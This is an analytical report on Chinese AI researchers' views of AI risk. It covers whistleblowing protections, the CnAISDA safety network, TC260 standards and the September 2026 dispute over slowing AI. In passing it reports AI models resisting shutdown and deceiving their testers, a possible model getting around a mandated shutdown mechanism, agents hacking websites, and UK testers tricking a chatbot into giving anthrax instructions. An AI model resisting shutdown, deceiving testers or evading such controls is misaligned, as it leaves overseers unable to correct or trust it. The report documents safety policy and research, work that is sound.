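SAIL Media organised the trip, which went from Beijing to Hangzhou, Shanghai and Shenzhen. Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected and was part of the group, estimates that the group talked to researchers from about 85% of the leading labs. Xu spent time with people from DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba Cloud and ByteDance's Seed, among others.

Nathan Lambert, an American who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, wrote the account that started the argument, *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, in Interconnects. He writes that far fewer Chinese researchers than American ones had "sophisticated opinions" about the economics or long-term social risks of AI, or any drive to influence them. "Their role is to build the best model," he concludes. When he asked more philosophical questions, even brilliant researchers who spoke good English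 were simply confused.

Staff at Moonshot told a British member of the group that AI safety research was "overrated", and that a company so short of computing power had little need to study the dangers of superintelligence. One employee worried more about jobs than about human survival, according to Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*.

The researchers did care about some kinds of safety. Xu reports that everyone he met thought AI should not do bad things. A developer who trained agents told Lingua Sinica's writer that the main difficulty was stopping them from hacking into websites. The developer's team had written its own safety framework, drawing on work by METR, the American testing organisation. Lab staff had dealt with such problems for months before the CAC published its opinions on agents.

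The age of the people Lambert and Xu met may explain some of the difference from America. Many of the core researchers were doctoral students in their mid-twenties, interning for a year or two with full access to the company's data and computers. Leading American labs rarely give interns core research to do. Lambert and Xu are therefore partly comparing students with older professionals, who have had more time to form opinions about society and have less to lose by stating them.

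### Temperament or the political system

Lambert's original post attributed the scientists' lack of opinions to "extreme humility" and said they did not want to comment on subjects they knew little about. He corrected this in a note dated 7 May, writing that humility could still play a part, but that the political and educational system in which the researchers had grown up and done well also shaped the habit. The corrected post says this system does not encourage "debates and opinions on how society should be structured and changed".

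Afra Wang, the only member of the group who had grown up in China, gives a mainly political explanation in *Mandate of AI* (2026). Wang thinks Lambert observed the researchers accurately but disagrees that a Chinese engineering temperament explains their behaviour. In her view, every society decides who may define the future long before it decides who will build it. In Silicon Valley, the industry's leaders have claimed that right, along with a duty to warn everyone else. In China, the state defines the future, and AI companies are one of its instruments. National plans already set out AI's purpose, which is mainly to make every industry more productive. Questions about unemployment, inequality or the meaning of human life belong to the state and the academic institutions it funds and endorses.

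On this account, a researcher who avoids such questions is following a division of labour that everyone in the industry understands. This fits with China's strongest public statements about AI catastrophe coming from senior academics such as Andrew Yao, but less well with the professor's remark to Labenz that colleagues did not share estimates of the chance of disaster.

When the visitors asked what AGI would be, researchers at several labs said it would be an AI that could replace them. This answer came up so often that both Wang and Xu wrote about it. Xu thought the researchers meant it, and saw wonder in their faces at the idea of building something more capable than themselves. Wang took it as "the wisdom of what not to say". When foreigners are writing everything down, the safest prediction is that AI will replace the researchers and the state's plans will succeed. The answer supports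 both readings equally well.

Someone who said they worked at one of the labs replied to Lambert in the comments on Interconnects. The commenter doubted that a strong engineering culture was enough to build superintelligence, and thought it would also take people "mature enough to take responsibility for intelligence" and able to think about society, politics and morality. In practice, the commenter wrote, these wider views are often overwhelmed by an engineering mindset "and also by power". The commenter did not specify whose power, so this could mean the Party's, managers', or both.

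The same employee told Lambert that the labs did have tribal rivalries, contrary to his impression, but that people had probably not wanted to show them to a visitor. If staff hid something as ordinary as rivalry between companies, they could also have hidden worries about their own products.

Another commenter blamed education, saying that Chinese universities teach engineers little outside their own subject, so engineers leave ethics to specialists. Many Chinese scholars write about AI ethics, the commenter said, but they seldom talk to the people building it. When a reader asked whether researchers were simply used to the government making such decisions, the commenter partly agreed, but added that Chinese people tend not to speak boldly on subjects outside their expertise.

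Xu's explanation combines temperament and politics. Researchers told the group that their government should and could work out how to make AI safe. American researchers who disagree with a government's approach can go on a podcast, lobby a legislator or campaign for a new law. Junior researchers in China have no comparable outlet, "so why waste your time and energy?" They gradually stop thinking about questions they cannot affect.

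This explanation is the most convincing because it also accounts for what the researchers did care about. They had detailed views on an agent that hacked into websites, which was a problem they could do something about. The explanation also means that a lack of interest can be sincere and still result from the political system.

### Lack of interest or caution

The evidence from the trip is thin. Lambert visited six institutions in Beijing, five of them companies, in 36 hours. At most companies the group met only a few people, who were trying hard to make a good impression. Some meetings took place in large conference rooms that made the visitors feel like foreign dignitaries, a setting Lingua Sinica's writer thought unsuitable for sensitive questions. The Beijing News, a Chinese newspaper, quoted an unnamed person who had met the group and called the visit a good opportunity to spread the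 influence of Chinese models overseas, a goal that talk of human extinction would not have helped.

The travellers' accounts are also less independent than they look. The writers heard many of the same conversations, and some commented on one another's drafts. Lambert estimates that only about 30% of them spoke Mandarin. But they had some of their conversations over pizza or in hotel lobbies, and White, who had spent several years building contacts in Chinese AI, says in *Eight Days in China* that many of the conversations were discreet.

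The subjects people avoid can help show whether they are cautious or uninterested. Cautious people should say least about subjects that annoy officials. Unemployment caused by AI is one, yet a Moonshot researcher brought it up. Loss of control is a much safer subject, since Chinese leaders and regulators have called for AI to stay under human control. A nervous employee could simply have agreed with them, so calling safety research "overrated" sounds more like an honest opinion.

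The group did get what looked like a guarded answer when they asked about open-weight models. A respected Chinese policy expert told them that safety researchers worried about how easily an ordinary individual could now advance frontier AI. Lingua Sinica's writer then asked directly whether open-source models concerned the expert, who paused briefly and said no. The expert's reason, that open source helps poorer countries develop, is close to the official position.

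Into Asia's *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab*, an April 2026 podcast interview, features Zhang Chi, who worked at Seed from 2025 to 2026 on a team that trained models to prove mathematical theorems, then became an assistant professor at Peking University. He described long but fairly relaxed hours, with a two-hour nap break after midday and one group meeting a week. The pressure came from benchmarks, because each team leader was responsible for particular scores and staff knew that falling too far behind American models would count against them in their performance evaluations.

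The interviewer asked Zhang whether the government had pushed the company's research in any direction. Zhang said he had not felt this and that the main goal was to catch up. He left because the work had become dull. Once the training software existed, most of the remaining work was cleaning data. Neither he nor the interviewer mentioned catastrophic risk. His one long-term worry was that if AI agents replaced his doctoral students, nobody would be left to do research when he grew old.

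Zhang spoke freely about ByteDance's shortage of chips and said that China was falling further behind. He became guarded only when explaining how some companies save time on training data, apparently by copying the answers of American models. He did not bring up catastrophe, and since he was willing to embarrass his former employer in other ways, this looks more like lack of interest than caution. But the interviewer never asked him about it, and he worked on a mathematics team, where he would have had little to do with safety testing.

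In principle, better evidence would not be hard to collect. Someone could survey two similar groups of lab staff in Chinese, one anonymously and one under their own names, using the same questions. A large gap between the answers would suggest that the named staff were being cautious. Another study could follow Chinese researchers who move to American companies. If they soon formed strong opinions about catastrophe, their surroundings would seem to matter more than their education, although people who choose to emigrate may differ from those who stay. Staff's willingness to talk also depends on the subject, since Labenz found company staff eager to talk about agents.

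### How American and British employees raise concerns

In the United States, current and former employees of AI companies have warned about AI's risks. In June 2024, 13 of them, from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, to let staff report risks anonymously to the board and regulators, and not to punish people who go public after other channels have failed. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI.

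Others resigned and explained why. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI the same spring and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. After journalists revealed the agreements, OpenAI stopped enforcing them. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) recounts that an Anthropic researcher more recently quit over self-improving AI and warned that its makers earnestly believe it could "kill us all" within a decade.

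Speaking up can still be risky. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, and he says one reason was that he shared a memo about weak security with board members. OpenAI denies this.

The law protects only some of these people. American whistleblower protections mostly cover reports of illegal acts, but according to the 2024 letter, many dangerous things an AI company might do are legal. California's SB 53 partly closed this gap in January 2026. It bars frontier developers from punishing staff who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to managers or the authorities, and it requires the largest developers to run an anonymous reporting channel. This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks, and it does not extend to leaks to newspapers.

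Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 covers workers in every industry, including those at Google DeepMind in London. A worker who reasonably believes that people's health or safety is in danger can tell the employer or a regulator, and can go to the press under stricter conditions.

By November 2026, dissent at the American companies had spread well beyond the few people who resigned. Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that anyone could safely release the companies' strongest internal models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted the companies to stop training. No comparable report has appeared about the big Chinese labs. Their staff may have fewer such worries or be less willing to share them with a journalist.

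### What a Chinese employee would risk

A researcher in Beijing has some legal protection too. In 2019 the State Council told officials to reward and strictly protect "whistleblowers" and other insiders who report serious violations or major hidden dangers. China's work safety law also forbids employers from firing staff or cutting their pay for reporting hazards. These rules are much better suited to reports of an existing hazard, such as a faulty boiler, than to concerns that a future model might deceive its developers. Since companies have no binding duty to test for loss of control, an employee whose company skipped the tests would have no clear violation to report.

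Going public would be riskier. Under China's Labour Contract Law, an employee who breaks a confidentiality agreement may have to pay damages. Employers can also bar senior staff and others who know their secrets from working for a competitor for up to two years, a restriction that California courts refuse to enforce. Since 2021, illegally supplying trade secrets to anyone abroad has been a separate crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, or more in serious cases. A researcher who gave a company's internal test results to an American journalist could in principle fall under this law.

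American law also punishes the theft of trade secrets, but since 2016 it has given immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime.

China's best-known whistleblower was Li Wenliang, a doctor who warned colleagues in a private chat group about a disease resembling SARS. Police in Wuhan reprimanded him in January 2020. He died of Covid-19 the following month, and in March the police withdrew the reprimand and apologised. A Chinese engineer thinking of warning about an AI catastrophe would remember the case.

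The closest parallel in AI was an accusation of dishonesty rather than a warning about danger. In July 2025, someone who claimed to work on Huawei's Pangu models posted a statement on GitHub, a site for sharing code, accusing colleagues of passing off other companies' models as Huawei's own. Huawei had denied a similar accusation a few days earlier. So Chinese lab staff do sometimes accuse their employers in public, but this person did so anonymously. It is uncertain how a court or an employer would treat a named researcher who warned about losing control of AI.

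The options researchers have after resigning may matter as much as the law. Kokotajlo went on to lead a small nonprofit, which published *AI 2027*. A Chinese researcher who quit in protest could look for a job at a university or another AI company, but would find almost no independent group to join. The shortage of nonprofits is partly a result of how little open debate there is, and it probably reduces that debate further.

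### Chen Deli, Liang Wenfeng and Eric Xu

A few senior people at Chinese companies have spoken publicly about the effects of AI. The clearest warning came from Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, on 7 November 2025. He shared the stage with the chief executives of five other technology companies at the government-organised World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, according to TechCentral's *DeepSeek warns of social upheaval from AI* (2025). Chen said he was "extremely positive about the technology" but viewed "the impact it could have on society negatively", as quoted in Gizmodo's *I View the Impact It Could Have on Society Negatively*.

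Chen was talking about jobs. He expected AI to start replacing some human work within five to ten years and to take over most of it within ten to twenty. At that point, he said, "tech companies must take on the role of defenders", according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek Researcher Warns of AI's Long-Term Risks at World Internet Conference*. DIGITIMES's *As AI advances, DeepSeek calls for moral accountability* reports that he wanted companies to tell the public which professions were likely to disappear. None of the remarks quoted in these reports concerns AI escaping human control.

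Chen's speech was still bold. Thorbecke (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse* that Chen had touched on a topic Beijing had "spent years trying to bury". The organisers let him speak, which suggests that a company the government values can say uncomfortable things about unemployment, at least when it sounds responsible and blames nobody.

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said much more, but in private. In July 2026 a transcript of a 3-hour-44-minute meeting spread across the Chinese internet. In *Despite China's 996 culture*, Royle (2026) describes the meeting as a session with staff, but Gelonghui, a Chinese financial site, published a version in which Liang begins by welcoming investors.

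The transcript is probably genuine but not exact. Li Lei and Wen Menghua of National Business Daily confirmed the meeting and its contents with institutions that had invested in DeepSeek (Li and Wen 2026, *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么?*). DeepSeek did not answer their questions. The business site Huxiu, which published the text on 23 July, warned that software had transcribed the recording and AI had edited it, so names, numbers and wording could be wrong.

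Liang told the investors that DeepSeek's goal was AGI. After agents, he expected the next big advance to be models that keep learning as people do. Such a model could develop its own successor, and he hoped this would make the rest of the work easier, including building robots that do housework and care for the elderly. He thought the change would be gradual but would speed up as AI did more of the research. Many Americans worry about this process, known as recursive self-improvement, but Liang described it only as something to look forward to, and he said the biggest risk was that his staff might leave.

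ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* also notes that the dangers of AGI never came up in Liang's informal talk. He may have left them out because he was asking people for money. Caution seems a less likely explanation, since he was frank about more awkward matters, such as DeepSeek's ability to buy chips that did not comply with the rules. Thorbecke reports that Anthropic, also raising money, warned investors of "existential" dangers in its share prospectus, but a prospectus has to list risks and an informal talk does not.

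He has been more critical in print. A DeepSeek paper that lists him as a co-author warns that agents can behave in "untrustworthy" ways, according to Thorbecke. Like the researchers the spring visitors met, he seems more willing to discuss faults in the systems he is building than what much more powerful systems might do.

Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk that American companies were debating, according to Thorbecke, who cites Reuters and doesn't give the setting. Xu said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged the need for balance. The Moonshot staff had made much the same argument in the spring, which gives developers who are behind a reason to hurry but no reason to prepare for the risks before they catch up.

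All three men hold senior positions, which probably made it easier for them to speak. Conference organisers invite people like them. The men deal with officials often enough to know roughly what is acceptable, and their companies would find it hard to disown them. A doctoral student on a one-year internship has none of these advantages. Lambert adds that China has no system like the popular American podcasts that turn scientists into public figures, although one of his readers recommended the Chinese interviewer Zhang Xiaojun.

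Seniority also brings constraints. Liang met Xi Jinping at a televised symposium in February 2025, and according to Gizmodo, nobody from DeepSeek spoke publicly after that until Chen did in November. Fan and Li (2026) report in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that when Liang's private talk leaked, DeepSeek told prospective investors it was suspending its second fundraising round. ChinaTalk says Liang was reportedly furious about the leak. Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher whose blog post about the "cruel arms race" spread that September, had much less authority than Liang but was more open about his doubts.

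## CnAISDA: a state-backed network in place of an institute

Rank also helps people who want the Chinese government to take AI risk seriously. In February 2025 a retired diplomat and a few of China's best-known professors launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks. They presented it abroad as China's AI safety institute. CnAISDA gives its founders an official platform for their worries about catastrophe, but it has no known budget, no laboratory of its own and no power over AI companies.

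### How the founders won approval

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the network's origins through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents and news reports. It calls the founders "policy entrepreneurs", people who use their position to promote a policy they believe in.

The founders had foreign contacts and were well regarded in China. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, runs Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). In 2019 she led work on AI principles that included keeping AI controllable. CISS has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since October 2019, according to its *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026). Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet, chaired the committee that wrote the 2021 norms on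 keeping AI under human control. Andrew Yao had won a Turing Award and received a public letter of praise from Xi Jinping. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Yao compared AI to a new species and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction.

Britain gave CnAISDA's founders an opening when it invited China to its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, despite objections at home. Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes there. A year later, ten governments and blocs held the first meeting of an international network of institutes in San Francisco. A few Chinese experts attended some sessions, but China was not a member. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) could not establish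 whether Beijing had been too slow to set up an institute or the organisers had wanted to keep China out. Either way, the founders could now offer their government a place in international talks on AI safety, which it wanted whether or not it worried about catastrophe.

In June 2024 Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, joined a panel at a Beijing conference where several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically to the idea of a Chinese institute. The next month the Communist Party's leadership called for a system of AI safety supervision, without specifying which risks it meant. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then tried to become the national institute, and some put up websites that made them look as if they already were. Zeng had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June, and in September he showed the United Nations a slide with nearly the same name that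 CnAISDA now uses in Chinese.

CnAISDA launched publicly at the Paris AI Action Summit, 15 months after the British summit. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing led the official Chinese delegation, which kept a low profile, according to Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*. Singer and colleagues think the government chose a network partly to avoid picking a winner among the rivals. The network still left out two of them, a Beijing institute that Zeng directs and a similarly named group in Shanghai.

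### Members, money and activities

CnAISDA has eight founding members: Tsinghua, Peking University, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Lab, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and two think tanks under the industry ministry, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID). CCID differs from the other members because it mainly promotes industry and had done little on AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may handle administration or may be there to argue for development against the safety experts. The network's address and phone number are at Tsinghua. When it launched, its website listed ten experts but no director.

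CnAISDA's English name puts "safety" before "development", and its Chinese name reverses them. In the English version of the founding text, the members want "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese version asks for early warning of such systems but doesn't mention thresholds. A threshold commits someone to measuring a model and acting on the result, so the members promise more in the version for foreigners.

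Both versions say that the world should be able to stop people from distributing and running dangerous models. This would mainly affect open-weight models, and therefore the leading Chinese companies. But in an article announcing the network, Fu defended open models, arguing that although they may be easier to misuse, outsiders can find their faults more easily.

In October 2025 Elmgren and colleagues reported that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. Nobody seems to have published newer figures. The first official to confirm the government's backing was Huo Fupeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. He said in July 2025 that several institutions had set up the network "with the support of the government", but did not explain what that support was.

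So far CnAISDA has mostly held events. More than 60 experts attended its Paris launch, according to *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. In July 2025 the network ran a three-hour session at the World AI Conference, the first of the conference's main sessions to focus explicitly on safety, where it issued an updated version of Chinese companies' safety pledges. By then five more companies had joined the original 17 signatories. Concordia AI thought the most notable moment of the session was a warning from CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials.

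A year later CnAISDA invited more than 70 people to a closed-door evening at the same conference. Yao opened it by naming three dangers: misuse, loss of control over long periods, and "cognitive erosion", presumably the weakening of people's own thinking. Researchers from Tsinghua presented new safety tests, and one from the Shanghai AI Lab presented a scale for rating safety capability. The guests included members of British and American delegations to the conference, according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. Safety institutes develop such tests, but these researchers work for CnAISDA's members and would probably have done the same work without it.

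### Comparison with the UK AI Security Institute

The British figures below come from the AI Security Institute itself, and the Chinese ones mainly from Elmgren and colleagues.

| | UK AI Security Institute | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|
| Money | £66 million a year | No budget of its own in October 2025 |
| Technical staff | More than 100 | None of its own in October 2025 |
| Access to models | Priority access to leading models | No known agreements with developers |
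| Published tests | Results drawn from tests of more than 30 models | None known in its own name |

China has more testing capacity than CnAISDA's own resources suggest, because CAICT and the Shanghai AI Lab both test models. But they also have other work, and no one at CnAISDA appears to have the authority to tell them what to test. The British institute can set its own priorities. It has recruited staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and in May 2026 a reporter watched four experts in its London office trick a chatbot into giving instructions for making anthrax, as The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes. Its Alignment Project also funds outside research, with backing from OpenAI, Microsoft and several foreign partners, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

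Access to models is a smaller problem in China than the table suggests, since testers can download most of the leading Chinese ones. ChinAI reports that CAICT also invites companies to register for its tests. But testers can download a model only once it is public, which is too late to advise the developer to hold it back. British testers still depend on companies to give them access voluntarily.

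Britain's lead in publishing is fairly recent. The AI Security Institute acknowledges in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had until then shared its results mainly with the government and AI companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* showed that models' success at apprentice-level hacking tasks had risen from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%. Among CnAISDA's members, the Shanghai AI Lab publishes frontier-risk results for well-known models, while CAICT usually hides companies' names. CnAISDA itself has apparently published nothing like the British and American tests of Kimi K3.

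Canada, France and India also built their institutes as networks of existing organisations. CnAISDA pays more attention to catastrophe than some of these do. When France and India announced their institutes in January 2025, neither mentioned that people might struggle to control advanced AI.

### Influence through people with rank

In Britain, someone without official standing could gain influence by warning about AI. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, published a newspaper article in April 2023 calling for a slower race towards "God-like AI". Two months later the government chose him to lead the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, which he still chairs. The American nonprofits also gained influence by raising the alarm, though much more slowly. Fu, Yao and Xue had official standing before they took up AI risk, and they raised it with people who already knew them.

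Working through the state gives Chinese AI safety advocates excellent access to senior officials. When Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning AI scientist, visited Shanghai in July 2025, he met the city's Party secretary, Chen Jining, one of the 24 members of the Politburo. Yao attended the meeting. Few directors of American nonprofits could expect a comparable one. British insiders also have good access. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, has also served as the prime minister's AI adviser, and she came from OpenAI rather than the civil service.

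Work can also move quickly once officials approve it. The standards body TC260 announced its working group on AI safety on 20 March 2026. The group held its first meeting 11 days later, and TC260 published its priorities the same week. Getting approval takes longer, as the 15 months before CnAISDA's launch show.

CnAISDA lacks independence. Chinese university presidents are generally Party officials, and CAICT and CCID answer to a ministry whose job includes growing the AI industry. None of CnAISDA's members has much reason to criticise a Chinese company by name, or to ask publicly why the network has tested nothing. A British nonprofit has no official position to lose if it criticises the AI Security Institute.

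An idea also needs a high-ranking sponsor, and some ideas are unlikely to find one. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) notes that Zeng and Huang Tiejun signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. CnAISDA lists Zeng among its experts, but its founding text does not propose one. A Chinese researcher who wanted a pause would have to persuade someone like Yao. There are few such people, and they are not young. Yao is nearly 80 and Fu is in her seventies.

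The founders also benefited from the work of outsiders in other countries. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, wrote the 2023 statement on extinction that Zeng and other Chinese experts signed, and Tegmark's nonprofit had been arguing about these risks for nearly a decade before the panel in Beijing. Insiders could bring the concern into Chinese politics fairly efficiently once others had worked out the arguments, but it is much less clear that they would have been the first to take up an idea that most of their colleagues thought absurd.

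### Whether the network has changed policy

Elmgren and colleagues doubted in October 2025 that CnAISDA had much influence within China. The Party had asked for a supervision system, but they describe the network as an engagement platform. Beijing's main priorities were economic growth and spreading AI through the economy, and it had probably backed the network largely to take part in international discussions. Cooperation with the United States was also difficult, especially after Washington put BAAI on its trade blacklist in March 2025. The researchers concluded that the network had so far taken little substantive action against risks on a global scale.

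In their earlier study, the same three researchers had proposed watching how seriously China's top leaders treated the subject at the World AI Conference and whether concrete commitments followed. Premier Li Qiang's speech in 2025 added little to what he had said the year before. In 2026, Xi warned about loss of control and called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The call for early warning also appears in CnAISDA's founding text, but the Politburo used very similar language in April 2025, and such phrases are common in Chinese emergency planning, so the overlap is weak evidence that the founders influenced the speech. Contributors to DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech were unsure whether it would lead to more safety research or only to tighter control of the industry.

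CnAISDA's members may not agree with each other either. The think tank that ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority in late 2025 was probably CAICT, which is a member, judging by the other work that AI Safety in China attributes to it.

TC260, a standards body under the CAC, provides better evidence of influence. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that academic debates about AI seem to have little effect on policy, while the CAC keeps its influence by working through TC260. TC260 publishes a broad AI safety framework, which reached its third version in September 2026. The framework is not binding, but according to the Carnegie Endowment, it can indicate which standards and perhaps regulations will come next. A seat on TC260 may therefore offer more influence over policy than speaking on conference panels.

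Two people featured on CnAISDA's website now have such seats. Zhou Bowen chairs the working group on AI safety, and Wei Kai of CAICT is one of its four vice-chairs. The group started with 89 member organisations, including the Chinese branches of Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Siemens, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026), a report from a European standards project. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that more than 350 people from over 200 organisations discussed 16 proposed national standards at the group's second meeting, in May.

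Two of the group's planned standards would be mandatory. One covers AI companions and should be ready in April 2027. The other covers agents that carry out tasks on a device or in the cloud. The CAC proposed it, and the state-owned phone company China Mobile is drafting it. Developers would have to provide for human intervention in high-risk operations, block abnormal behaviour and build in an emergency shutdown. Some participants objected that nobody had clearly defined an "agent" and that binding rules could hold back a young technology. SESEC gives no publication date for the agent standard.

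A compulsory shutdown mechanism would help keep AI under human control. But it would not show whether a very capable model might try to get around it, which is what Yao and Zeng worry about. The working group may also care more about security than about loss of control, since its other three vice-chairs come from a police research institute, the national cybersecurity emergency team and a state centre that evaluates IT security.

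Nobody has shown that CnAISDA got Zhou his position, and as head of a leading state-backed AI lab, he would have been a natural choice anyway. The work on agents also had a more ordinary cause in the OpenClaw craze, which brought a string of official warnings. Concordia AI expected the craze to speed up the writing of standards considerably.

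## The September 2026 dispute over slowing AI

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow how fast they make their models more capable. Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI said they agreed. Amodei wanted the slowdown to be worldwide and wrote that it would "require cooperation with China". Two days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman warned against fear-mongering. The same day, however, a Chinese standards body published a long official document that described AI models resisting shutdown and deceiving their testers. Chinese officials evidently accepted that much of the danger was real, but objected to the people raising it and to the proposed slowdown.

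### From Amodei's essay to the Washington summit

Amodei proposed a "worldwide pacing of the frontier". According to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), he also wanted to keep "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible" and still supported export controls on advanced chips. Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that he called on the United States to curb China's AI capabilities while arguing for the global slowdown.

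On 13 September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, published the essay on AI security that opens with "public-opinion warfare". *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that he listed six main risks, including one to the security of China's political regime. Chen also named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as serious risks to the computer systems that run China's essential services, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). He probably finished the essay before he could have read Amodei's.

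China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied on Monday 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The wording in Xinhua's Chinese report was a little milder. There, Guo said that spreading various "threat narratives" served nobody's interests. That phrase could cover claims about the threat from China as well as from AI, though Xinhua's headline writer took it to mean AI. Chinese state media called the American proposal a "Cold War playbook".

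The new document, the third edition of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, came out that Monday at the opening of a national cybersecurity week in Jinan, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). The first two editions had also come out in September, in 2024 and 2025, so the third was not a reply to Amodei.

On Tuesday a Bloomberg reporter asked Guo to explain his position and to say how China assessed risks such as the use of AI to make biological weapons, according to the Chinese news site Guancha. His second answer was much softer. He said the "incredible speed" of AI's development made it all the more important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". He cited the new framework as evidence of China's efforts. But no country or company could find the solution alone, he added, according to Xinhua's *AI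 development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026).

The title of a China Daily commentary the following week, *AI needs a steering wheel more than it needs brakes* (2026), sums up the position Chinese officials settled on. They were willing to discuss how to direct AI but not whether to slow it.

Xi Jinping then visited Washington, where the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next meeting by November, and to open a channel for reporting incidents. This continued an AI dialogue they had launched in May, which Concordia AI reported at the time. Neither government agreed to the slowdown Amodei had sought. Trump had called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy". Before the talks, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same way, according to SCSP.

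### Export controls and distrust

If American and Chinese companies both halved their pace, the Americans would keep their lead and the Chinese would lose some of their chance to catch up. If the chip controls also remained, they would slow the Chinese companies even further. Some analysts already regard the controls as a form of pacing that the United States has forced on China. Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia says that Beijing sees AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and won't put it at risk after spending years narrowing the gap.

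Someone who sincerely fears a catastrophe can still want the United States to keep its lead, because a country that is far ahead can slow down without being overtaken. But this gives China no reason to agree, since it would have to stay behind so that the United States felt safe enough to slow down.

American officials have also described the race in terms that make a sincere offer hard to believe. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the journalist Derek Thompson that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said it would be "all over" if America lost AI to China. Sheehan doubts that superintelligence would give either country such a decisive advantage, and says that nuclear security experts doubt it too. Thompson writes in *How China Thinks About AI* (2026) that he often hears Americans argue that America can't slow down unless China does, and that China won't. Chinese developers can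 reason the same way about America.

The distrust predates Amodei's essay. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology specialist at the Asia Society, talked to people in the Chinese AI industry at the World AI Conference in July. They complained more about export controls and American trade blacklists than about tariffs, and most often asked Washington to take Chinese firms off the blacklists. Several argued that if Americans really cared about safety, they would let China have more chips, because laboratories short of computing power are more likely to cut corners. They were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) does not name these people or give their number. The argument for more chips serves the industry's interests, but it may be partly true.

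The new Chinese framework classifies foreign export controls as an AI safety risk because they could cut off supplies of chips, software and services. By late October, however, China had announced AI export controls of its own.

Lim (2026) argues in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* that Beijing also wants an equal say when countries set AI standards. It has been building an alternative, the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026, none of them a major Western democracy.

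The two sides may still agree about the dangers. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that Amodei and the Chinese government had "more common ground than people might assume". He pointed out that the new framework covers autonomous agents, the hacking abilities of frontier models and recursive self-improvement, all of which also worry American researchers.

### What a Chinese researcher risks by agreeing

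After 14 September, a Chinese scientist who publicly agreed with Amodei would have been backing a proposal the foreign ministry had just dismissed. Colleagues could also ask why the scientist was supporting someone who wanted China to stay behind. Even without orders, a department head might hesitate to put the scientist forward for a promotion or a seat on a government committee.

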